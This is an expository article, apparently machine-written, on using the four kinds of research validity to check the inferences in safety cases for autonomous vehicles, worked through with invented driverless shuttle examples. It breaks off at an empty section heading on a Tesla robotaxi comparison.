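# Construct, conclusion, internal and external validity in safety cases for autonomous systems

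## Safety cases and the four kinds of validity

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies in the nuclear, rail, aviation, oil and medical industries have long written safety cases, and developers of autonomous systems now write them too. Here, an autonomous system is a physical machine that senses, decides and acts without a human controlling each action, such as a robotaxi, a shuttle bus, a ship, a drone or a mobile robot. Much of the evidence for its safety consists of measurements, such as kilometres driven, simulated encounters and crash counts.

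Researchers in psychology and the social sciences have spent decades cataloguing the ways a measurement can fail to support a conclusion, and they group these failures under four kinds of validity. Construct validity is about whether the measure represents what the claim names. Conclusion validity is about whether the numbers support the claim. Internal validity is about whether the claimed cause produced the result, and external validity is about whether the result holds elsewhere. The same failures can occur in a safety case.

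Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to a series of industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These led to the view that operators should argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The actual one missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins connects this failure with confirmation bias, in which people writing a safety case presume that the system is safe and collect evidence that agrees. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has also criticized current practice for this bias.

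### Claim, argument and evidence

Most safety-case notations descend from the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who in the 1950s described how people argue when they cannot prove their conclusions. In his model, an arguer supports a claim with data and a warrant, which is the reason for thinking the data bear on the claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier indicates how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal describes the circumstances in which the claim would not hold.

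A hypothetical driverless shuttle for a university campus stopped short of a pedestrian dummy in all 400 trials on a test track (data). Its developer concludes that the risk of striking a pedestrian on campus is acceptably low (claim), because a shuttle that stops for the dummy will stop for people (warrant). Measurements showing that the dummy looks like a person to the shuttle's sensors would be backing. "Unless the pedestrian is a small child" would be a rebuttal.

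Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines; the SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a widely used alternative. In GSN, a fragment of the shuttle's safety case would contain these elements:

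| Element | Role | Text in the shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus route |
| Context C1 | Scope of the claim | Mapped campus roads, up to 25 km/h, daylight, no snow |
| Strategy S1 | How the sub-claims support G1 | Argue over each hazard in the hazard log |
| Assumption A1 | Statement taken as true without support | The hazard log lists every credible hazard |
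| Goal G2 | Sub-claim | The risk of striking a pedestrian is acceptably low |
| Solution Sn1 | Reference to evidence | Report on 400 braking trials |

The context element holds the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers designed it for, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Arrows run from G1 to S1, then to G2, then to Sn1.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) allows a strategy between two goals but not between a goal and a piece of evidence, so there is no separate box for the warrant that a shuttle which stops for a dummy will stop for people. The author can defend this warrant by attaching a justification to the goal, or by adding an assurance claim point, a marker that refers the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in the evidence. Otherwise, the diagram shows only an arrow between the goal and the evidence. The Safety-Critical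 Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN documents what its author asserts but does not establish that it is true.

Assurance engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, an inference or an item of evidence. An example is "The sensors detect the dummy more easily than a child in a dark coat." The idea is close to Toulmin's rebuttal, and the 2021 version of GSN added ways to show such challenges in the diagram. Hawkins goes further and has authors look for challenges to each level of the argument before they develop the next.

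### Why learned systems put more weight on measurement

For conventional machinery, an engineer determines a safety integrity level for a function, and the standard prescribes the measures against software faults for that level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a product of the ExamAI project, found that this approach was unavailable for many autonomous machines because the European Machinery Directive and its related standards covered software that produces safety-relevant behaviour, but not software based on machine learning, on which autonomous mobile robots commonly depend. The project instead proposed assurance cases, of which safety cases are one type. In an assurance case, the developer chooses measures for the particular machine and argues that they are sufficient.

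Machine learning causes the difficulty because it removes much of what an assessor would otherwise inspect. In conventional software development, engineers write a detailed specification and check the program against it, but in machine learning a set of examples largely replaces the specification. For instance, developers collect images of pedestrians and train a model on them instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. An assessor can review the images and the training process, but someone has to run the model and count its errors to learn how well it recognises pedestrians.

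The environment adds to the difficulty. Designers of a factory press can list most of the situations it will meet, but a shuttle on an open road meets cyclists, roadworks, low sun and people in costume. The ODD restricts the conditions without listing what can happen within them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the safety consultancy Adelard, sets out the usual reasoning that a system is safe if its requirements capture safety adequately and it meets them both now and in the future. Each step is harder to justify for an autonomous system, because requirements for an open environment are hard to complete, a learned component is hard to check against them, and both the system and its surroundings change after deployment.

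In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) use the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems as the standard for identifying gaps in the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument. They propose extending conventional approaches within one holistic framework, which they say "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

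Measurement is still not enough by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance, and there are statistical reasons why road testing in particular falls short. The older methods are also still needed. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that autonomy leaves existing safety processes in place but requires additions, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The University of York's *SACE* (2022), guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments that the university revised in July 2026, likewise assumes that an ordinary safety process exists and runs alongside it. But a larger share of the argument now depends on inferences like the one between G2 and the track report, so the quality of those inferences matters more.

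### From two kinds of validity to four

Early in the twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to slight, unintended cues from the people asking the questions. Observers had wrongly inferred from his correct answers that he could do arithmetic.

*Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of Shadish, Cook and Campbell's (2002) textbook on experiments, defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity comes in degrees and is a property of inferences, not of methods. Even a randomised experiment does not guarantee a valid inference, since participants may drop out unevenly or the sample may be too small to detect the effect. Similarly, a track test in a safety case is neither valid nor invalid in itself. The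 same test report may strongly support the claim that a shuttle's brakes respond within the specified time but only weakly support the claim that the shuttle is safe around pedestrians.

Donald Campbell introduced the first two types, internal and external validity, in 1957. Internal validity concerned whether the experimental stimulus made a difference in this specific instance, and external validity concerned the populations, settings and variables to which the effect would generalise. Campbell later explained that he did this partly because students had wrongly come to think that randomisation took care of every threat to an experiment. Campbell and Julian Stanley kept both types in 1963.

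In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four kinds of validity. They added statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether cause and outcome vary together, and construct validity, which concerns the step from what a researcher did and measured to the general idea it represents. They separated construct from external validity partly because the list of threats had grown too long to remember under one heading, according to the 2002 textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. The textbook redrew the boundary by function, so that construct validity now covers the labelling of everything in a study, including its people and settings, and external validity covers whether a causal relationship holds when those things vary.

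Researchers still dispute the boundary between construct and external validity. The evaluation researcher Charles Reichardt argued in 2008 that the two are equivalent in this system, and *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) rejects his argument. Shadish and colleagues admit that they and others have used the labels in several incompatible ways, and urge writers to define them at each use.

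A threat to validity is a specific reason why an inference might be wrong. The published lists of threats come partly from reasoning about what a causal inference requires and partly from criticism of past experiments. Shadish and colleagues treat the lists as rules of thumb that help experimenters anticipate criticism, and they expect the threats drawn from past criticism to change with experience. Reducing a threat to one kind of validity can weaken another kind. Randomisation often strengthens internal validity while weakening external validity. A more varied group of participants strengthens external validity, but the variety adds noise, which weakens conclusion validity.

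### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose the operator of the campus shuttle installs new braking software at the end of May. Its staff count 30 emergency stops in the three months before the change and 18 in the three months after, over equal distances. They write in the safety case, "The new braking software made the shuttle safer." This claim has a different weakness under each kind of validity.

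*Conclusion validity*, short for statistical conclusion validity in Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, concerns whether the software and the stops vary together, and by how much. Emergency stops are few and irregular. If they occur independently and the true rate never changed, 48 stops over two equal periods would split at least as unevenly as 30 and 18 about 11 per cent of the time. The drop is suggestive, but it could plausibly be due to chance.

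*Internal validity* concerns whether the software change caused the drop in emergency stops. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the treatment. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the operator has to approximate it, and the spring months are a poor substitute. Students leave in June, and there are fewer emergency stops on an emptier campus with any software. A mechanic may also have replaced worn brake pads in the same week as the software change.

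*Construct validity* concerns whether the words in a claim accurately describe what was measured and what caused it. The operator counted emergency stops and wrote "safer", but software that brakes too reluctantly would also reduce emergency stops, while striking more people. The cause can be mislabelled too. If the same release also lowered the shuttle's top speed, the inference that installing it caused the drop may still be internally valid, but the operator would be wrong to credit the braking software with the effect of the lower speed.

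*External validity* concerns how widely the causal relationship holds. The operator observed one shuttle on one campus in a dry summer, but the claim is not limited to summer. The benefit might disappear on wet leaves in November, in another town, or after the next software release. The claim has to hold throughout the operational design domain (ODD), and the evidence may cover much less than that.

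In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the set of conditions. Such questions are exhaustive because the claim can be false in exactly four places. If α or β is wrong, construct validity fails; if "causes" is wrong, internal validity fails; and if γ is wrong, external validity fails. This scheme counts chance findings as failures of internal validity, whereas Shadish and colleagues give them a separate type. The operator's sentence omits γ, which Esterling and colleagues consider a common omission.

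They illustrate the danger with a fictional laboratory that randomly sends jurors in one Californian county either a plain reminder or a postcard threatening penalties. The threat raises turnout by 10 per cent. The laboratory recommends enforcement messages to courts in general, then repeats the same experiment in the richer county next door and finds no effect. The randomisation was sound both times, but the researchers could not learn from it which feature of the postcard had worked or what conditions it needed.

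### Logical validity, validation and test scores

In logic, an argument is valid if its form guarantees that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. "The developer has eliminated every hazard in the log; the log contains every hazard; so no hazard remains" is logically valid, but it does not establish its conclusion if the log is incomplete. Hawkins notes that the arguments in safety cases are mostly inductive, so their evidence makes the conclusion probable but not certain. Esterling and colleagues argue that a causal generalisation follows deductively from a study only if the researcher adds premises about internal, construct and external validity. Those premises need support from theory and subject knowledge as well as from the study's design. An argument can therefore always be made logically valid by stating its weak points as assumptions, but readers still have to ask whether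 those assumptions are true.

Validation, unlike validity, is the engineering activity of checking that a system meets the needs of its intended use. A team can carry out every test in its validation plan and still draw an inference with poor external validity from the results, for instance because the plan contained no tests in rain.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, has moved away from separate types of validity. *Validity, Statistical*, an encyclopedia entry, largely follows the unified view that centres on construct validity. In an influential 1989 definition, Samuel Messick called validity an "integrated evaluative judgment" of both the inferences and the actions based on test scores. Shadish and colleagues object that an action, such as hiring someone, cannot be true or false, and that people should evaluate actions by criteria besides truth. This distinction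 is useful in assurance because the four types bear on whether the claims in a safety case are true, while the decision to put the shuttle on the road also depends on how much risk is acceptable and to whom.

### The four types in assurance practice

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes growing interest in safety cases for AI-based systems and services, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes developers and regulators as increasingly reliant on them. Researchers in neighbouring fields use the four types of validity to assess their own studies. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), on AI in secure software engineering, applies all four to a case study of 141 samples from one Italian company. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) is closer in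 subject, but it examines the validity of the research on assurance cases, not of the cases themselves. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of automated-driving testing with 21 practitioners at a car company, also assesses its own research, using three of the types.

The most closely related work is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). It adopts the four types of validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability, and turns them into 33 guidelines. These apply to trials that randomly assign who gets access to an AI system and measure how people perform, rather than to safety arguments about a machine.

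No standard or paper appears to apply all four types of validity together to safety cases. Doing so therefore applies ideas from research methods to assurance and is not an established assurance procedure. This does not settle whether it catches anything that existing assurance tools miss.

Applying the four kinds of validity to safety cases also means broadening their definitions. Shadish and colleagues wrote the definitions for studies of cause and effect, but many claims in safety cases state only a rate, such as "the shuttle has fewer than one injury crash per million kilometres". For such a claim, conclusion validity has to cover the uncertainty of the rate, and external validity has to cover whether the rate will persist. Internal validity doesn't apply until someone explains why the rate is low.

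## Finding the inferences that need checking

Before checking whether the inferences in a safety case are valid, a reviewer has to go through the document and list every point where one thing is used to support another. In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, most of these points are arrows, which the reviewer can follow one at a time, but prose takes longer. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety reports manufacturers of automated vehicles publish often only imply a line of argument. The reviewer then has to reconstruct it by looking for phrases such as "this demonstrates" or "the trial confirms".

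### Assurance claim points

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed dividing a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the developer has reduced each risk, and the confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. Assurance claim points, drawn as small black rectangles on the lines of the diagram, link each step of the safety argument to the part of the confidence argument that defends it. There are three types:

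- An *asserted inference* is a step from lower claims to a higher one.
- An *asserted context* is a list, definition or assumption that the author treats as suitable for the argument.
- An *asserted solution* is a step from a piece of evidence to the claim it supports.

The campus shuttle's diagram needs four claim points. One belongs on the inference that the shuttle is safe if its developer has dealt with each hazard in the log. Two belong on the context, one on the operational design domain (ODD) and one on the assumption that the hazard log is complete. The fourth belongs on the link between the braking report and the claim about pedestrians.

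At each point, the author must justify believing the assertion, identify what remains unknown and explain why that is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues call each such gap in knowledge an assurance deficit. An author can accept a deficit if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument hardly depends on it.

Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish the trustworthiness of evidence and context from their appropriateness. A test report is untrustworthy if the testers departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version of the software. A sound report is inappropriate if it does not bear on the claim. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. The document is untrustworthy if someone cited the wrong version, and even an accurate document is inappropriate if a patient has altered the pump. They consider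 trustworthiness generally easier to argue than appropriateness.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added claim points to GSN in 2021. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) attaches them to items such as the list of hazardous scenarios and provides templates for the confidence arguments. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the idea with operational claim points, which link the design-time argument to separate arguments about operation.

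A large safety case has too many links to give each one a confidence argument. The 2011 proposal gives priority to the links behind the most important risk reductions, and Loba and colleagues want authors to explain which links they selected. A reviewer should still list every link before selecting any, so that none is left out of the ranking. Claim points show where to ask questions, but "appropriate" is a broad test, which the four kinds of validity divide into narrower questions.

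### A town shuttle with five items of evidence

In this invented example, a developer tested ten driverless shuttles on a 6 km loop through a town, at up to 30 km/h, with an attendant on board who could press a stop button. The trial ran from March to November, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The town now wants to run the shuttles without attendants, all year, from 6 a.m. to midnight. In its safety case, the developer draws five claims from five items of evidence.

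1. *Detector test.* The pedestrian detector found 9,940 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. Its recall, the share of the pedestrians present that it found, was 99.4 per cent. Claim: "The shuttle detects pedestrians reliably."
2. *Simulation.* Version 3.1 of the driving software completed two million simulated scenarios without a collision. Claim: "The shuttle avoids collisions in the traffic it will meet."
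3. *Road trial.* The shuttles drove 400,000 km with attendants on board and injured nobody. Claim: "The shuttle is safe on the town loop."
4. *Braking proof.* The braking monitor is a small program separate from the driving software. Engineers proved mathematically that it commands full braking within a tenth of a second whenever the sensors report an object in the shuttle's path within 10 metres. Claim: "The monitor prevents collisions."
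5. *Software fix.* In mid-September, after 300,000 km of the trial, the developer replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1 to correct late braking at crossings. Attendants logged 26 incidents in the 100,000 km before the change and 12 in the 100,000 km after it. Claim: "The fix made the shuttle safer."

### Restating the claims

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote Adelard's templates for autonomous systems, consider a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. They propose "concretion", which means defining part of the claim more precisely. Rushby (2024), summarising a method called Assurance 2.0, also asks for precise statements about the system and its environment.

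For the four checks, a claim is precise enough when it names the system version, the conditions, the comparison, the outcome and the setting. The reviewer fills in these five parts twice, first from the evidence and then from what the town intends to do. Starting with the evidence is a modest protection against the confirmation bias that Hawkins describes, because the reviewer records what happened before reading the claim back into it. The road trial looks like this:

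| Part of the claim | What the trial recorded | What the claim has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.0 for 300,000 km and 3.1 for 100,000 km, with an attendant | Version 3.1 without an attendant |
| Conditions | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., March to November | 6 a.m. to midnight, all year |
| Comparison | None | Human-driven buses on the same streets |
| Outcome | No injuries in the attendants' reports | Injuries and deaths per kilometre |
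| Setting | The loop as it was during the trial | The loop as roadworks and new buildings change it |

Wherever the two columns differ, the original claim contained an unstated generalisation. The restated claim is that version 3.1, running without an attendant on the town loop from 6 a.m. to midnight all year, will injure or kill people no more often per kilometre than the human-driven buses there. The trial supports this much less well than it seemed to support "The shuttle is safe on the town loop", because only a quarter of the distance was driven on version 3.1, and all of it was driven with an attendant.

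Published templates need the same treatment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) starts from the claim that the autonomous driver is "safe enough to operate in the considered operational design domain". The operational design domain supplies the conditions and part of the setting. The claim does not identify a version of the driver, and "safe enough" stands in for both the outcome and the comparison until the developer adds its own criteria for acceptable risk. Wagner and Carlan also recommend links that always retrieve the latest version of each piece of evidence. The links keep the documents current, but someone still has to judge whether results from the old software apply to the new.

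The reviewer's list should also include the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. They often leave side claims out of their own diagrams to save space, but warn that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. For the road trial, the side claim would be something like "the attendants made no difference to the result", which most developers would want to check once they had written it down.

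### Which questions each item raises

| Item | Construct validity | Conclusion validity | Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector test | Does finding people in images mean noticing them in time to stop? | How precise is 99.4 per cent if many images show the same people? | Does the detector respond to people, or to backgrounds that go with them? | Will it find people at night or in winter clothes? |
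| Simulation | Does avoiding a simulated collision represent safe driving? | How many of the two million scenarios are really different? | Did the software avoid the collisions, or did the simulated pedestrians step aside? | Which situations on the loop are missing? |
| Road trial | Does an absence of reported injuries represent safety? | How high could the injury rate be if 400,000 km produced none? | Did the software prevent injuries, or did the attendants? | Will the record continue without attendants? |
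| Braking proof | Does the proved property mean "safe"? | No sampling question, but are the proof tools sound? | Would the monitor's command be what prevents a collision? | Do the proof's assumptions hold on the road? |
| Software fix | Does a logged incident represent danger? | Could chance explain a drop from 26 to 12? | Did the fix cause the drop, or did the end of the tourist season? | Will the improvement last through winter and later versions? |

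Only "The fix made the shuttle safer" and "The monitor prevents collisions" are explicitly causal claims. The other three also raise a question of internal validity, because the safety case attributes the results to the shuttle's software. The incident figures also come from the last 200,000 km of the road trial, so careless logging by the attendants would weaken both items. Hawkins and colleagues recommend looking for deficits that several lines of argument share.

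### Why the braking proof still needs checking

A proof covers every case its model allows, so nobody has to check whether the engineers tested enough braking events or whether those events were typical. The SACE guidance treats this as the main advantage of formal verification over testing. It still advises developers to use proofs cautiously and combine them with testing. The proved property has to capture the intent of the safety requirement, and the model has to represent the real system and its surroundings.

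The town shuttle could satisfy its proved property and still hurt someone. If it brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 km/h, it stops in just under 7 metres, including the distance it covers in the first tenth of a second. That is well within the 10 metres at which the monitor has to act. But if a child runs out 4 metres ahead, the monitor brakes as the engineers proved it would and the shuttle still hits the child. Full braking may also throw a standing passenger to the floor. The proof establishes that the monitor issues a command, but the safety case is worded as if it established that the monitor prevents collisions.

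The theorem's assumptions can also fail, even though the theorem itself remains true. If wet leaves reduce braking to 2 m/s², the shuttle needs about 18 metres to stop, so an object reported at 10 metres is already too close. If low sun blinds the camera and the sensors report nothing, the monitor will not brake.

John Rushby discusses two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes on his page about assurance cases at the research institute SRI. In both, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off, apparently because a single sensor was faulty. As far as Rushby could tell, the software met its requirements, and the fault lay in the design. A proof that it met them would therefore have been correct but would not have prevented the crashes. Rushby treats a proof as one item of evidence. The rest of the safety case has to show that the model matches the real program, that the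 formal specification matches the intended one, that the verified version is the one in use, and that the assumptions hold.

### Faulty arguments this step exposes

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected faults they had seen in numerous safety cases, mainly for autonomous ground vehicles. In many of these faulty arguments, the evidence is genuine and the problem is an unstated inference.

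A developer may argue that enough safe driving with a human safety driver justifies removing the driver. *Proven In Use* (2019) warns that such an argument fails if the new use differs from the old in a way that affects safety. Its example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a navigation system because of its record on Ariane 4. The system failed on flight 501. For the town shuttle, the difference is that the attendant would be gone. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a vehicle and its supervisor form a combined system, and the failures that testers observe depend on both. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (2019) adds two related mistakes: assuming that the supervisor never misses anything, and routing the stop button through the computer it is supposed to override.

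Records of human driving can mislead in another way, which Kane and colleagues call the human filter. Suppose an automatic emergency brake works badly on tight bends, and human drivers habitually slow down there. The brake's record will look good, but an autonomous vehicle that takes the bends faster will expose the weakness.

Software changes produce another group of faults. *The "Small" Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (2019) argues that a change affecting few lines of code is not necessarily minor, since one bad line can be catastrophic. In the "fly-fix-fly" approach, developers repair each problem they meet on the road and count all their mileage as evidence. Kane and colleagues object that no failure ever counts against such a system if someone can explain it away. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so anyone relying on road testing alone has to restart the mileage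 count after each repair. By that rule, the town shuttle has 100,000 km of evidence instead of 400,000. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that records can look misleadingly clean because staff may stop reporting failures with minor consequences. Reduced reporting could partly explain the shuttle's drop from 26 incidents to 12.

For simulation, the unstated inference is usually that the scenarios include everything important. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) points out that even with a perfect simulator, engineers still need to know which rare events to simulate. Rerunning the same scenarios until the software passes removes only the bugs that those scenarios can expose. People also design tests around distinctions that make sense to them. *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a hypothetical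 system that has learned from accidental patterns in its training data to use shirt colour to predict who will step into the road. Its testers vary the weather and the pedestrian's size but do not think to vary shirt colour. A developer who combines several sensors may also assume that they fail independently, even though the same conditions can affect all of them.

Compliance with a standard can hide assumptions about people. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets engineers relax the requirements on a component if a competent driver could control its failure. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) lists what drivers do in these cases, such as pressing harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails or steering through a tyre blowout. If the town shuttle is built on a conventional vehicle, its driving software must now do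 these tasks. None of the five items of evidence addresses them. A reviewer would find this gap by putting a claim point on the context, where the safety case cites the base vehicle's certification.

Some omissions are harder to detect. Kane and colleagues describe developers who dismissed a fault as "unrealistic" without data, and give the example of a lightning strike on a moving vehicle. An omitted hazard has no evidence and no arrow of its own, so a reviewer can catch it only by checking the assumption that the hazard log is complete.

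## Checking construct validity: does the evidence measure safety?

The town shuttle's safety case uses the words "safe" and "safer". To check whether its evidence measures what these words mean, a reviewer defines safety, lists its parts and matches each measure to a part. The reviewer then looks for parts of safety that no measure covers, and for measures that change for reasons unrelated to safety.

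### Defining safety and listing its parts

Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND Corporation report that began with a request from Uber's self-driving unit, found no standard definition of safety for automated vehicles. They defined it as eliminating, minimising or managing harm to the public, and they concentrated on harm to people. For the town shuttle, a reviewer could divide safety into five parts and compare them with the road trial:

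| Part of safety | What the trial measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injuries in the attendants' reports | Injuries that people noticed only later |
| Severity | Nothing, because the shuttles injured nobody | How badly the shuttle would injure someone at 30 km/h |
| Who bears the risk | Nothing | Separate figures for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles |
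| Rule-breaking | Nothing | Speeding, and failures to give way at crossings |
| Near misses | Incidents that attendants logged | Incidents that they did not notice or did not log |

Rule-breaking and near misses can be used as evidence in a safety case in two ways. A reviewer who thinks a safe vehicle must obey traffic law will count each violation as a failure in itself, but one who cares about violations only because they may lead to injuries will need evidence that they do. Authors often don't say which they mean, though it determines what evidence they need.

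The incident log also varies for reasons unrelated to danger, such as how tired an attendant is or whether a manager has just asked for better records.

### Proxy measures and RAND's four criteria

Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to count in a trial the size of the shuttle's, so developers measure something more frequent in their place. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call these proxy measures "leading" measures, and they call crashes, injuries and their costs "lagging" measures. They wrote in 2018, when automated vehicles operated only in small numbers, and they proposed four criteria for any measure of safety:

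- *Valid*: the evidence correlates with safety.
- *Reliable*: the measurements are consistent, objective and stable.
- *Feasible*: developers can collect the evidence at reasonable cost and in reasonable time.
- *Non-manipulatable*: developers cannot easily tamper with the measure or game it.

By "valid" they meant construct validity, which they classed as a type of internal validity. Shadish and colleagues keep the two separate.

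The same measure can do well on these criteria in one setting and badly in another. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues rated crashes that cause at least $5,000 of damage as a measure with high validity on public roads. They suggested its validity could be low on a test track during development, because the vehicle hits balloon cars and dummies and someone has to estimate what a real crash would have cost. They also pointed out that a simulator could produce the same crash rate 5,000 times in a row, and so be very reliable, even if that rate had little relation to the one on real roads.

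They added the demanding condition that the link between a proxy and the outcome should not depend on the circumstances. A proxy that indicates crash risk well at high speed but poorly at low speed would fail it.

### Miles driven and disengagements

Distance driven shows how much opportunity a vehicle has had to crash. Developers need it to calculate a crash rate, but it is a poor measure of safety by itself because they can add miles by driving on empty roads. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues saw no relation between mileage and safety without information about how difficult the driving was.

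In a 2020 opinion column for Automotive Testing Technology International, Ziv Binyamini repeated a question from Chris Urmson of the self-driving company Aurora, who asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry area without traffic are comparable to 100 miles in Pittsburgh. Binyamini, whose company sells an alternative way of measuring test coverage, called many test miles "dumb miles". Companies still announce mileage totals. In December 2026, Tesla reported 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included supervised driving.

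A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or a human driver takes it. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements. The count depends partly on when drivers choose to intervene, so a company can lower it by telling them to intervene less. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also warned that drivers may lose skill and attention as takeovers become rarer.

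Some companies simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, to help identify which takeovers were necessary. The result then depends on how good the simulator is rather than on the driver's judgement. Drivers may also take over too readily if they believe that only necessary takeovers will count.

Despite these objections, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues considered disengagements informative when a developer demonstrates a fairly stable version of the system before deployment. A takeover at that stage suggests that the vehicle is not ready, and it may have prevented a crash that would otherwise appear in the results. They offered no data on whether vehicles with fewer disengagements later crash less often. The town shuttle could not use the measure after launch because it would have no attendant to take over.

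### Time-to-collision and other criticality metrics

Criticality metrics describe how close an encounter came to a crash. The best known is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their course and speed. If the town shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h and a pedestrian is standing 12.5 metres ahead, the time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds. On a dry road the shuttle can stop in just under 7 metres, so the pedestrian is in little danger. On wet leaves, with the same time-to-collision, it needs about 18 metres and hits the pedestrian. More generally, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues say that the relationship between time-to-collision and crashes depends on the driver's abilities and the brakes.

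The metric also misses some dangerous situations. When a cyclist rides parallel to the shuttle, 20 centimetres away, time-to-collision is undefined because the two paths never meet, yet a wobble would cause a crash. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, works better at crossings but is also undefined in the cyclist's case.

A developer could raise the shuttle's time-to-collision by making it brake hard at the slightest uncertainty. It would then stay further from objects ahead, but cars behind would hit it more often and standing passengers would fall.

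Another weakness is that neither metric distinguishes the road user who created the danger from the one who responded to it. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues wanted to measure what they called roadmanship, the ability to avoid creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create. The closest candidate they found was a count of violations of the safety envelope, a boundary around the vehicle, in distance or time, that other road users should not cross. One proposed set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines safe distances ahead and to the side, right of way, and when to be cautious because something blocks the sensors' view. It also assigns responsibility for each violation. In 2018 the car industry had not agreed on how to define these envelopes.

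Extreme value methods use the most severe near misses to estimate how often crashes happen. Comparing those estimates with real crashes can help test whether a criticality metric predicts crashes. If researchers found a link between the metric and crashes for human drivers, it would need fresh evidence for a shuttle that reacts within a tenth of a second.

### Rule compliance

Traffic infractions are the only leading measure for which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite evidence about later crashes. Human drivers who commit more infractions later have more crashes, and the relationship is strongest for right-of-way infractions such as failing to yield. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues provisionally assumed that this could also apply to automated vehicles, but acknowledged that it might not. One reason for doubt is that a person who runs red lights may be careless in other ways too, whereas software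 may break one rule because of a single fault and otherwise drive well.

The number of infractions can also fall while safety gets worse. Crossing an unbroken white line is sometimes the best way to avoid a crash, so a developer who programs the vehicle never to cross one improves its infraction record but removes a way to avoid crashes. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues preferred records from the vehicle to police records, because police notice only some infractions. They found no comparable infraction rates for conventional vehicles, so they had no human benchmark.

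Infractions can reveal driving behavior that injury counts omit, even without a proven link to crashes. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi* Tesla (2026), the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was examining reports that Tesla robotaxis had exceeded speed limits near schools. None of the incidents involved a collision or an injury, so Tesla could still report that its robotaxis had injured nobody.

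### The Tesla robotaxi comparison

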